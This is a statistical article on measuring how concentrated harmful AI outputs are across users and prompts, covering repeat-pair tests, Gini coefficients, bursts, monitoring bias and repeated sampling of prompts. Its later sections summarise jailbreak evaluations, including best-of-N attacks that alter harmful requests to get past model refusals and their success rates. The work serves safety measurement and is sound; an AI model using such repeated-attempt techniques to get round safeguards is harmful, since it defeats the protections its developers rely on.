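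Blanc and colleagues note that Paninski's original analysis of the test had a flaw, although the algorithm is correct. Later work proved the same √N/ε² bound by other methods and for all values of ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that counting repeat pairs achieves this bound. According to *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020), the repeat-pair test also gives high-probability guarantees on its own, whereas earlier guarantees were so weak that researchers had to run several tests in parallel.

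These results give the order of magnitude, and the constants in the proofs can be very large. To distinguish a CV² of 1 from one of at most half that with 75% reliability, the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires 3,200 × √N incidents, or about a million for N = 100,000 users. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a sharp version. The signal-to-noise ratio is about Mε²/√(2N), and it must reach about 2.5 for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. For ε = 1 and the same 100,000 users, that requires about 1,100 incidents.

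The worst case in these theorems is a useful benchmark, but real risks may be more unequal. The next table assumes that risk follows a gamma distribution. It shows approximately how many incidents a test based on repeat pairs needs for an 80% chance of detecting the inequality, again with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

| CV² | Risk carried by top 5% | 100,000 users | 1 million users | 100 million users |
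|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,400 | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| 3 | 34% | 590 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 10 (as in B) | 61% | 240 | 750 | 7,400 |

The developer with a million users and five serious incidents a month would need over twelve years to detect inequality as extreme as B's. A service with a thousand times as many users and the same incident rate per user would detect it much sooner, because it would need only about thirty times as many incidents.

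The limit holds under several conditions, and changing them can make the problem easier or harder.

Detecting concentration takes more incidents when nobody knows in advance which units are risky. Blanc and colleagues give the example of a distribution confined to a random tenth of N categories. Detecting this takes on the order of √N observations, but someone who knew which tenth it was would need hardly any. A developer who lists a suspect 10% of accounts before the period begins can therefore test that list with very few incidents. If the listed accounts were no riskier than others, the chance of three incidents all falling on them would be one in a thousand, though this calculation doesn't hold for a list drawn up after the incidents.

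A developer who keeps only a list of flagged accounts doesn't know the total number of users, N, and so needs users with three incidents to detect unequal risk. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017) studies this case, where the number of incidents needed is on the order of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). For 100 million users, N^(2/3) is about 215,000, while √N, which applies when N is known, is 10,000.

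The incidents must also be independent and the units equally exposed, since bursts and unequal use produce repeat pairs too.

### What a low number of repeats rules out

A test that finds no significant excess of repeats does not show that risk is equal. In Blanc and colleagues' definition, a test that runs continuously returns "reject" or "plausible" after each observation. It never returns "accept", because after any number of observations there is still some unequal distribution that the test could not have distinguished from equality.

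To rule out concentration, an analyst has to decide how much would matter and then check whether an interval for CV² excludes it. If the number of repeat pairs is roughly Poisson, standard tables give an upper limit for its expected value. Dividing that limit by R₀ gives an upper limit for 1 + CV².

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users and five repeat pairs, the number expected in population A. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of pairs is then 10.5, so CV² is at most about 1.1. The riskiest 1% of users therefore carry at most 11% of the risk, by the ceiling derived from the variance. These data rule out population B but not a CV² of 1.

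Now suppose there are 100 incidents and no repeats. The upper limit for a count of zero is 3.0, and R₀ is only 0.05, so CV² could be as high as 60. The riskiest 1% could account for 78% of the risk. Both datasets would pass a test for equal risk, but only from the larger one could the developer conclude that suspending the riskiest users would prevent few incidents.

A CV² of 60 is not a firm limit, because it assumes that the repeats are spread over many users. If one user carries 4.7% of the risk and everyone else shares the rest equally, CV² is about 225, yet that user would still have at most one of the 100 incidents about 5% of the time.

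The variance of the number of repeat pairs shows why the shape matters. Write pᵢ for the units' shares of the risk and η for the sum of their squares, as in the corrected Herfindahl index. Diakonikolas and colleagues derive

Var(R) = [M(M − 1)/2] η(1 − η) + M(M − 1)(M − 2)(Σpᵢ³ − η²)

The first term is nearly the Poisson variance. The second arises because one incident can add several pairs, as when a third incident on a unit adds two. *On Differentially Private U Statistics* (2024) writes the bracket Σpᵢ³ − η² as a sum over pairs of units, each weighted by the squared difference between their shares, so it is zero when all risks are equal. A test of equal risk can therefore omit the bracket, but an interval for unequal risks must include it. Populations B, C and D all have 55 expected repeat pairs, but their standard deviations are 8.1, 7.4 and 8.8. The Poisson interval is only slightly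 too narrow for B and D, but it would be much too narrow if most of the repeats came from a few users.

A lack of repeat incidents is evidence against unequal risk across accounts only if repeats were possible. A developer who suspends every account after its first incident will never see a second one from the same account, however unequal the risks are.

### Comparing two groups

Comparing how concentrated incidents are in two groups of users, or before and after an update, usually takes more data than detecting concentration in one group. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, detecting that CV² exceeds some small γ takes on the order of √N/γ incidents, while estimating the sum of squared shares to within a fraction γ can take √N/γ². For γ = 0.1, the second number is ten times the first, apart from constants.

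Researchers often get intervals for an index by resampling. Bernasco and Steenbeek suggest the jackknife, which recalculates the Gini coefficient with each place left out in turn and derives a variance from the results. When counts are sparse, this variance mostly reflects uncertainty about the number of incidents rather than their concentration. For populations A and B after one period, the jackknife gives each Gini coefficient a standard error of about 0.0003, nearly all of which reflects the number of incidents. The coefficients differ by about 0.0009, or two standard errors of the difference, while the numbers of repeat pairs, 5 and 55, differ by almost six standard errors.

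The bootstrap repeatedly resamples users with replacement and recalculates the index each time. If no user in the data has two incidents, no user in any resample does either. Every resample then gives a corrected index of 0, so the interval has zero width, although for 100 incidents the true CV² could be 60. With one or two repeats, the interval depends on how often those users happen to be drawn. Resampling incidents instead of users is worse, because an incident drawn twice looks like a repeat. With 1,000 incidents, this creates about 500 false repeat pairs in each resample.

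Thinning solves a different problem, which is that the Gini coefficient and the top shares depend on the mean, λ. One deletes incidents at random from the group with the higher λ until both groups have the same λ, calculates the index, and averages it over many random deletions. This leaves each unit's relative risk unchanged but discards most of the evidence. If one keeps a fraction q of the incidents, only q² of the repeat pairs remain on average.

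Here is an invented comparison between the personal and business accounts of one service. No user has more than two incidents.

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents | 4,000 | 250 |
| Mean per user (λ) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Repeat pairs | 100 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Repeat pairs expected at equal risk (R₀) | 40 | 0.62 |
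| R/R₀, an estimate of 1 + CV² | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 95% Poisson interval for 1 + CV² | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 14 |

Incidents are more concentrated among business accounts, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Thinning the personal accounts to the same mean, λ, keeps a quarter of their incidents, which leaves about 1,000 incidents and six repeat pairs. Their coefficient rises to 0.9951, the same as for business accounts, so the difference between the two coefficients came from the difference in λ. But if all accounts had equal risk, the coefficient at this λ would be 0.9950. Thinning makes the two coefficients comparable, but at this λ the Gini coefficient hardly responds to differences in risk.

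The repeat pairs allow a better comparison, and they need no thinning because R/R₀ does not depend on λ. The ratio is about twice as high for business accounts, but they have only three pairs. If CV² were the same in both groups, the 103 pairs would be divided in proportion to R₀, and business accounts would have 1.5% of them, or 1.6 on average. They would have three or more about 21% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' values of 1 + CV² is 0.4 to 5.8.

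So the developer has strong evidence of unequal risk among personal accounts and some evidence among business accounts, where chance would produce three or more repeat pairs only 2.5% of the time. It is still unclear which group is more concentrated. If the true value for business accounts is twice that for personal accounts, the developer would need about 20 repeat pairs among business accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 620 incidents, two and a half times as many as it has.

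## Unequal use and incidents that come in bursts

Counts can depart from the Poisson baseline even if every user has the same risk per use. Some people send far more messages than others, and a single session can produce many harmful replies. When counts are sparse, either effect can create more repeat pairs than real differences in risk do.

### The same counts from unequal use

Population B has 100,000 users whose risks follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.1. Assume they all send the same number of messages, so they differ only in their risk per message. In a new population, E, every message carries the same risk, but the number of messages per user follows that same gamma distribution. A user's expected number of incidents is the number of messages times the risk per message, so it has the same distribution in both populations. Both have about 45 users with two incidents and about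 55 repeat pairs. No statistic computed from the incident counts alone can distinguish B from E, however long the users are observed.

The two populations call for different responses. Suspending every user who had an incident would prevent about 100 of the next 1,000 incidents in either population. In B, the service would lose about 1% of its messages. In E, it would lose 10%, because the suspended users are mostly those who send the most messages, and turning away every tenth message at random would prevent just as many incidents.

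Chatbot use is very uneven. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) give figures in *Bowling with ChatGPT* for WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models by people who got free access in exchange for sharing their data. They also collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and compared them with those of 300 WildChat users who met the same conditions. The last column below gives CV² for the number of conversations per user.

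| Data | Users | Conversations per user | Standard deviation | CV² of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, everyone | 2,641,054 | 1.8 | 247.9 | about 19,000 |
| WildChat, sample of regular users | 300 | 418.3 | 974.5 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT volunteers | 300 | 460.8 | 531.1 | 1.3 |

If every conversation carried the same risk, the ratio R/R₀ would be one more than the figure in the last column. Even among the volunteers, there would be 2.3 times as many repeat pairs as equal use would produce. In WildChat as a whole, about 95% of users had a single conversation, and a few had a very large number. If 1,000 incidents were scattered at random over its conversations, about 3,600 pairs of incidents would share a user, compared with 0.2 if everyone used the service equally.

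The WildChat figure is probably too high for a commercial service. The log identifies users only by a scrambled IP address, and for that reason *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users over time, treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution. It also discards WildChat data from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation. Some of the busiest "users" may therefore be programs or shared networks. The figure for the volunteers is probably too low, because that study excluded light users. B's CV² of 10 lies between the two figures, so ordinary differences in use could plausibly produce all of its repeat pairs.

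Other data show the same unevenness. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that, in more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release, 2% of the people who generated fiction accounted for over 80% of the fiction conversations. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of 47,379 agents on an AI-only social network produced 76% of all posts and comments. If every post and comment carried the same risk, that 1% would also account for about 76% of the incidents in the long run.

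### Counting against exposure

The remedy is to compare each user's count with what that user's exposure would produce. If user i sent a share eᵢ of all messages, the expected count at equal risk per message is M × eᵢ, and the expected number of repeat pairs becomes

R₀ = [M(M − 1)/2] × Σ eᵢ²

When all users have equal shares, this formula reduces to the earlier one. A user who sends ten times as many messages as another is a hundred times as likely to have both incidents in a given pair, so a few heavy users can raise R₀ considerably. In population E, R₀ is 55, which matches the number observed. To get a p-value by simulation, one assigns each incident to a random message instead of a random user.

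If heavy users are neither riskier nor safer per message than light ones, R/R₀ now estimates 1 + CV² for the risk per message. If heavy users are safer, the ratio can fall below 1 and hide real differences. An alternative is to weight each repeat pair by how surprising it is:

Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1)/eᵢ, divided by M(M − 1)

This averages 1 if all users have the same incident rate per message, and more than 1 otherwise, whether or not risk is related to use. But one repeat incident involving a very light user can dominate the result.

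The Lorenz curve can also account for exposure. The adjusted curve ranks users by incidents per message, from highest to lowest, and plots the cumulative share of incidents against the cumulative share of messages instead of users. If all messages are equally risky, this curve approaches the diagonal in the long run, but it starts far from it. After one period in population E, the users with at least one incident have sent about 10% of the messages. The curve therefore reaches 100% of incidents at about 10% of messages, and its Gini coefficient is at least 0.90. The adjusted curve, like the ordinary one, should therefore be compared with a chance baseline.

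Message counts can misstate exposure, because someone who sends a thousand coding questions gives the model few opportunities to mishandle a conversation about self-harm. A developer can adjust for this by weighting each message by the average incident rate for its topic. Sharma and colleagues found that these rates differ widely. Heavy users may also use the model differently. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes an OpenAI chart in which users above the 95th percentile of usage use seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the median paying user.

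Adjustment can also remove some of the difference between users that the developer wants to find. If the question is who misuses a model, correcting for topic has this effect because the choice of topic is part of the misuse. Similarly, dividing by the number of messages gives a low rate to a user who tries 500 times to get round a model's refusals and succeeds once.

### The dartboard index

Economists faced the problem of exposure when they studied whether industries cluster geographically. California has a large share of most industries because it has a large share of all manufacturing. Plant size also matters, because an industry with four big plants will have most of its workers in at most four states, wherever the plants are. Ellison and Glaeser (1997), in *Geographic Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, correct for both. Their baseline is an industry whose plants are placed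 at random, with each state's chance of getting a plant equal to its share of manufacturing employment.

Let sᵢ be state i's share of the industry's employment, eᵢ its share of all manufacturing employment, and zₖ plant k's share of the industry's employment. The raw measure of concentration is

D = Σ (sᵢ − eᵢ)²

A plant lands in state i with probability eᵢ and brings its whole workforce with it, so it adds zₖ²eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) to the variance of that state's share. Summed over all plants and states, this gives the value of D to expect from darts, (1 − Σeᵢ²)H, where H = Σzₖ² is the Herfindahl index of plant sizes. The index subtracts that value and rescales the rest:

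γ = [D − (1 − Σeᵢ²)H] / [(1 − Σeᵢ²)(1 − H)]

Ellison and Glaeser's index averages 0 if the plants' locations are random and 1 if all plants always choose the same state. Under their model, its average does not depend on the number of plants, their sizes or how finely the map is divided. H is large for the US vacuum cleaner industry, where the four largest plants employed about 75% of the workers, so the formula subtracts a large amount.

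Ellison and Glaeser applied the index to 459 manufacturing industries. Of these, 446 were more geographically concentrated than expected by chance, 369 of them by more than two standard deviations, though many of the 446 exceeded the expected level only slightly. The index was 0.005 for soft drinks and 0.378 for carpets.

For AI incidents, users take the place of states, messages the place of total employment, and incidents the place of plants. If every incident counts once, H is 1/M. With equal use as well, the formula reduces to

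γ = (η̂ − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where η̂ is the corrected Herfindahl index. The dartboard index is thus the same correction, shifted so that equal risk gives 0, and extended to unequal exposure. In population E it averages 0. In B it averages 0.0001, although B's risks are extremely unequal. Ellison and Glaeser call industries above 0.05 highly concentrated, but they had 51 areas. With 100,000 users, the figure to look at is γ(N − 1), which estimates CV² if use is equal and is 10 for B.

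### How the counting rule decides the number of repeats

H also corrects for bursts, because harmful outputs are grouped in sessions much as workers are grouped in plants. In an invented case, a service with 100,000 equally active users records 200 harmful outputs in a month, from 20 sessions with ten outputs each. Seventeen users had one such session each, and one user had three, on consecutive days.

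| What counts as one incident | Incidents | Repeat pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful output | 200 | 1,200 | 0.2 |
| A session with any harmful output | 20 | 3 | 0.002 |
| A run of such sessions on consecutive days | 18 | 0 | 0.002 |

Counting outputs makes the evidence of concentration look much stronger than it is, because 900 of the 1,200 repeat pairs are two outputs from the same session. Those pairs show that a session that goes wrong tends to keep going wrong. The other 300 link different sessions of the one user who had three, and they become three pairs if we count sessions instead. If the 20 sessions were independent, three would fall on one user by chance about once in nine million months, but sessions on consecutive days may well belong to a single project. Counting each run of days as one incident leaves 18 incidents and no repeats, and 18 is far too few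 to draw any conclusion about differences between users.

The dartboard index is 0.016 when computed from the outputs with sessions as the plants, and it has the same value when each session is counted once. The index removes the repeats within sessions, but someone must still decide where one burst ends and the next begins.

The effect of bursts on the ratio can be written down for sessions that occur independently. Let λₛ be the mean number of harmful sessions per user, and S the number of harmful outputs in such a session. If one counts outputs, then on average

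R/R₀ ≈ 1 + CV² + E[S(S − 1)] / (λₛ E[S]²)

The last term comes from the bursts. It is divided by λₛ, so it grows as incidents become rarer, and even tiny bursts matter in sparse data. Suppose that population A, where everyone has equal risk, has 950 harmful sessions, of which 50 produce two outputs and the rest produce one. These 1,000 outputs form about 55 repeat pairs, as many as in B. A logging error that recorded 5% of incidents twice would have much the same effect.

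One can check for bursts by computing the ratio over periods of different lengths. In the formula, a period ten times as long makes λₛ ten times as high and cuts the burst term to a tenth, but lasting differences in risk still add the same amount. A ratio that falls steadily as the period grows therefore points to bursts.

A burst can last longer than one session. Gupta and colleagues reproduce the prompts of a WildChat user who asked for a story about the same time-travelling news editor, with small changes, in more than 30 conversations over several days. Had the request been for something harmful, counting by conversation would have turned one project into more than 30 incidents. Totals also depend on whether conversations or users are counted. Fiction makes up 34% of the conversations in the same study, but only 7.1% if each user counts once.

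The best counting rule depends on the purpose. Outputs are the right unit for measuring total harm and for judging a tool that interrupts a session after the first harmful reply. In the invented case, such a tool could prevent up to 180 of the 200 outputs. Separate episodes are more informative for decisions about accounts, because suspending a user after a burst prevents only later bursts. Since the number of repeats depends heavily on the rule, a developer should choose the rule before counting and also report the result under at least one other rule.

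### Lasting differences, or one incident leading to the next

Grouping outputs into episodes does not explain why some users have several episodes. These users may have been riskier all along, or their first incident may have made the next more likely, for example because they had found a prompt that works. Greenwood and Yule (1920) faced the same question about industrial accidents in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. They distinguished both possibilities from pure chance and thought both would play a part in reality.

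One of their examples is a group of 648 women who worked on six-inch shells in a munitions factory for five weeks.

| Accidents | Women | Expected at equal risk | Expected if risks follow a gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The 301 accidents form 143 repeat pairs, about twice the 70 expected by chance. Equal risk fits badly and the gamma distribution fits well, which seems to show that some women were more prone to accidents than others, though Greenwood and Yule chose the gamma distribution for its convenience. They also solved the case in which each accident changes the chance of the next, known as contagion, but found the formulas too laborious for general use. A simpler formula that approximates one form of contagion fitted two of their three main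 examples fairly well, and the gamma model fitted all three. Because the simpler formula covers only one form, this comparison could not test contagion in general.

It later turned out that one form of contagion gives exactly the same distribution as gamma risks. The mathematician George Pólya had described an urn from which one draws a ball, then returns it along with more balls of the same colour, so that each success makes further successes likelier. In the version for events in time, everyone starts with the same rate λ, and after t periods a person with x incidents has the rate

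λ(k + x) / (k + λt)

The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution with shape k, as in the Poisson–gamma method. With B's values, a user's rate after one period is 0.009 incidents per period if they have had no incident, and 0.1 if they have had one.

The same formula applies to population B, where nobody's risk ever changes, but there it gives the average risk of users who have had x incidents. Users with one incident have an average risk of 0.1 because those who were riskier from the start are more likely to have an incident. The two processes also match in the timing of incidents, so nobody could tell them apart even from a complete record with dates.

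In *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, Feller criticised the habit of inferring contagion whenever a Pólya-type distribution fitted the data well. Feller wrote that none of the distributions then in use justified that conclusion. For instance, goals in football matches show a "contagious" distribution, which may mean that scoring encourages a team or that some teams are better. Feller had already treated these distributions as one class in a 1943 paper, whose summary in *Abstracts of Papers* (1943) includes those of Greenwood and Yule, of Pólya and of the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

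The dartboard index has the same limitation. Plants may cluster because a place suits the industry, as California's climate suits wine, or because they benefit from being near one another. Ellison and Glaeser prove that both causes have the same effect on expected concentration, so the index measures their combined strength. They doubt that finer features of the data could separate the two causes.

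The cause matters to a developer because it affects whether blocking a user's first harmful reply prevents later ones. Blocking it prevents some later incidents if each incident makes others more likely, but leaves the user as risky as before if the cause is lasting differences in risk between users. If a filter catches some harmful replies and misses others more or less by chance, the developer could distinguish the causes by comparing the later records of users whose first harmful reply the filter caught with those of users whose first one it missed.

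### Removing triggered events

Contagion is easier to recognise if its effect fades, because incidents then cluster in time. Mohler and colleagues simulated this case with a self-exciting process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate at the same place. They used 1,000 places whose background rates followed the same gamma distribution as in their earlier simulation. Each event triggered 0.7 further events on average, and these could trigger others. The cluster started by each background event therefore averaged about 3.3 events, including itself, and 70% of all events were triggered by earlier ones.

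If the triggered events followed slowly, the Poisson–gamma estimate worked nearly as well as without any triggering. If they followed quickly, it failed. Mohler and colleagues then estimated from the times of the events how likely each one was to be a background event, discarded those with a probability below one half, and fitted the model again. These are the averages:

| | Events | True value | Raw counts | Poisson–gamma | Poisson–gamma, triggered events removed |
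|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top 5% | 2,500 | 0.219 | 0.565 | 0.517 | 0.286 |
| Share of top 5% | 5,000 | 0.219 | 0.462 | 0.427 | 0.203 |
| Gini coefficient | 2,500 | 0.544 | 0.864 | 0.842 | 0.643 |
| Gini coefficient | 5,000 | 0.544 | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.511 |

With 2,500 events, the Poisson–gamma method corrects only a small part of the error in the raw counts, because it treats the bursts as lasting differences between places. Removing the triggered events corrects most of the rest. With 5,000 events, the bursts distort the estimate less, as the formula for bursts predicts. But the estimated top share is still almost twice the true value unless one removes the triggered events.

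The test was favourable, since the removal step assumed the same kind of process that had generated the data. There were also at least 2.5 events per place, far more than there are serious AI incidents per user. However, a developer can group many related incidents directly, because its logs record sessions and the text of the prompts. Police records do not show which crimes belong together, so the groups have to be inferred from timing. Neither approach helps with Pólya's kind of contagion, whose effects do not fade in this way.

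### Repeats that depend on who gets checked

A developer counts only the incidents that its monitoring finds, and the monitoring itself can produce a pattern that looks like contagion. Suppose that 100,000 users with equal risk have 10,000 harmful conversations in a period, and that routine checks find a tenth of them. Once these checks flag a user, reviewers read all of that user's conversations for the rest of the period. The checks flag about 1,000 users, on average halfway through. Those users then have about 50 more harmful conversations. The reviewers find all of them, whereas routine checks would have found five. The records therefore contain about ten times as many repeat pairs as chance would produce, nearly the same ratio as in population B.

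To avoid this, the developer can count only the incidents that routine checks detect, provided those checks apply to all users in the same way. The log must then record how each incident was found. Incidents that routine checks miss at random do not bias the ratio R/R₀, but they leave fewer repeat pairs to estimate it from.

False alarms have the opposite effect if they are spread evenly over users, because they dilute the real incidents. If only a fraction π of the flagged incidents are real, the CV² of the flagged counts is π² times the CV² of the real risks. With B's risks and 1,000 flags, the expected number of repeat pairs is 55 if all the flags are correct, 17 if half are, and 5.5 if a tenth are, which is barely above the 5 expected by chance. A tenth is not unusually low for rare incidents. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation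 in 1,000, only about 9% of its flags are correct, even if it catches every harmful one.

Real classifiers may make more errors on some users than on others. A novelist who writes crime scenes or a nurse who asks about overdoses could set off the same false alarm week after week. A classifier that misclassified one of the 30 story requests in WildChat would probably have misclassified most of the others. These errors add repeat pairs, and the flagged users may have caused no harm.

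Repeat pairs are few enough for a person to read them all. If half of the 1,000 flags in B are wrong, the 17 or so repeat pairs involve only about 35 conversations, and about 14 of the pairs will be two real incidents. Checking a random sample of all the flags would show that about 500 are real, and 500 incidents would produce 1.2 repeat pairs by chance. The ratio is then 11, as it would be without the false alarms.

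## Prompts: concentration that repeated sampling can measure

A developer can rerun a prompt, but it cannot rerun a user's month to see whether the same incidents would happen again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers, and a researcher can collect thousands of them under identical conditions. If each prompt gets t answers, the mean number of harmful answers per prompt is λ = t × p̄, where p̄ is the average probability that an answer is harmful. A large enough t makes λ so high that chance adds little to the indices. This design also avoids two problems with user data, because every prompt has the same exposure and an answer in one run cannot trigger an answer in another.

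### One answer or ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this with five fairly small open models and 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT. They first collected one answer per request with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of one). They then collected 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A classifier judged which answers were harmful.

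| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one, 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five requests, or 1.6% of the prompts. Read as a top share, this means that 1.6% of prompts cause all the harm. The Gini coefficient is 0.984, which is just the share of prompts without a harmful answer.

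The two tests also differ in whether the model's answers were greedy or random. A greedy answer can be harmful when most random answers to the same request are not, and vice versa, so the larger sample may explain only part of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B at first had fewer requests with at least one harmful answer than Qwen2.5-7B, but it had more after 1,000 random answers per request.

The 74.0% does not show that harm is spread widely either. It amounts to about 232 requests, but a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one with 5,000. Suppose the five requests from the greedy test fail half the time, and the other 227 fail once in 1,000 answers. The five would then produce 92% of all harmful answers, and the first reading would be nearly right. If the five instead fail once in 100 answers, they would produce 18%. Both cases fit the published percentages, so measuring concentration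 requires the number of harmful answers to each request.

### How much the prompts really differ

We can tell from the percentages that the requests differ in risk. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues found that 11% drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B in 100 tries. If all requests carried the same risk, each try would have about a 1 in 860 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and practically every request would draw one within 10,000 tries. But 26% of the full set drew none in that many tries. Chance cannot explain this, so the requests' probabilities must range over orders of magnitude, from well above one in 1,000 to well below it.

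If a single prompt produces x harmful answers in repeated sampling, the relative error in its estimated probability of harm is about 1/√x, or 10% for 100 harmful answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. (The paper gives this example but misprints the upper limit as a tenth of this value.) For a probability of one in 10,000, reducing the error to 10% takes about a million answers.

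A developer can learn whether risks differ without sampling every prompt this heavily. OpenAI could rerun only the 34 of its 54,218 simulated coding tasks on which GPT-6 Astra received a severe flag, 100 times each. A task's chance of being among the 34 is proportional to its risk, so the rate of severe flags in the reruns would average (1 + CV²) times the overall rate. If all tasks carried the same risk, the 3,400 reruns would produce about two severe flags. If risks were as unequal as in population B, where CV² is 10, they would produce about 23.

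### Which figures settle

The next table shows how the results for an invented set of prompts change as the number of answers grows. The prompts' probabilities follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.14% and a shape of 0.37, which reproduces Llama-3.1-8B's results after 100 and 10,000 answers.

| Answers per prompt | λ | Prompts with any harmful answer | Gini of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
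| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.14% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 1.3% | 0.987 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 11% | 0.908 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 44% | 0.758 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 74% | 0.703 |
| 100,000 | 137 | 89% | 0.695 |
| No limit | | 100% | 0.694 |

The last column is also the Gini coefficient of the estimated probabilities, because dividing every count by the same number of answers leaves the shares unchanged. By 10,000 answers, the coefficient is within 0.01 of its final value. The proportion of prompts with at least one harmful answer keeps rising, because every prompt with a probability above zero will eventually produce one.

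The share and the Gini coefficient behave differently because they depend on different prompts. In large samples, the share grows only when a low-risk prompt fails for the first time. The Gini coefficient depends mostly on the riskiest prompts. These produce most of the harmful answers, so their rates are known first. The invented set should not be used as an estimate for Llama-3.1-8B because it may contain too few high-risk prompts. Its prompts would produce a harmful first answer about once in 700 requests, far less often than the greedy test found.

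*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives how fast the share grows. If the prompts' probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then for large t

share with any harmful answer ≈ 1 − C × t^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how many prompts have probabilities close to zero. If it is small, many prompts are nearly safe and the last of them take a very long time to fail.

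The paper tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, which attackers had altered to get past the models' refusals. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the share after 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed rate as its true probability. The simpler method gives a request with no success in 100 attempts a probability of zero, so it cannot predict a later success for that request. An index computed from raw counts has the same flaw, because it assigns zero risk to every prompt without an incident.

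We can learn little about the top of the distribution from the success of these predictions. A beta distribution could fit the nearly safe prompts well enough to predict the share, yet be wrong about how much of the harm comes from the riskiest 1%. Successful attacks were also common in this test. In most combinations of attack, model and judge, more than 85% of the requests had succeeded at least once after 1,000 attempts.

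*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 and 100 answers per prompt for 90 prompts and four models. For every model, the share of prompts without a failure was lower with 100 answers than with 3, while the estimated failure probabilities settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. But two of the models failed in 8% and 20% of cases under the paper's broadest definition of failure, which includes incoherent answers and answers that do not clearly refuse. If a failure happens once in 10,000 answers, collecting 50 answers to each of the 90 prompts would more likely than not produce no examples of it.

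Sampling only three answers per prompt can make failures look concentrated when they are not. If every prompt had a 6.5% chance of failure on each answer, about 82% of prompts would show no failure in three answers, but nearly all would fail at least once in 100. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), states that its three-answer test is not meant to estimate failure probabilities.

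Broadwater's comparison used temperature 0, at which the model in principle always picks the most probable token. Answers still vary somewhat but may be very similar, and Broadwater warns that correlated answers would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Temperature also affects concentration. If a model always gave the same answer to a prompt, each prompt would fail either every time or never, and more answers would add no information. A Gini coefficient measured at temperature 0 may therefore not apply to a service running at a higher temperature.

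### Errors by the judge add up

A judge that wrongly flags a tiny fraction of safe answers will, given enough answers per prompt, flag at least one for almost every prompt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if every answer were safe and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 39.5% of prompts would have at least one false flag after 50 answers.

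They also asked Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests 100 times each and applied three automatic judges to the answers. A judge that looked only for missing refusal phrases flagged at least one answer to every request. A trained classifier did so for 80% of the requests, and a language model following written criteria did so for 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

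In Angell and colleagues' experiment, with 10,000 answers per request, one false flag in 7,400 answers could produce a flagged answer for 74.0% of requests, the share found for Llama-3.1-8B. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge makes fewer errors than that. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer from Olmo, so random errors there cannot exceed about two in 100,000 answers. At that rate, errors alone would flag about 18% of requests for Llama too. Most of Llama's 74.0% should then be real, unless the judge wrongly flags its answers more often than Olmo's.

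Random false flags affect the Gini coefficient less when real failures are much more common than false flags. When failures are rare, false flags distort the coefficient just as they distort counts by user, and collecting more answers does not reduce this distortion.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A test set of 1,000 prompts is unlikely to contain the kind of prompt that turns up once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky such a prompt would be from the riskiest ones in a small set. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

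ψ = −log(−log p)

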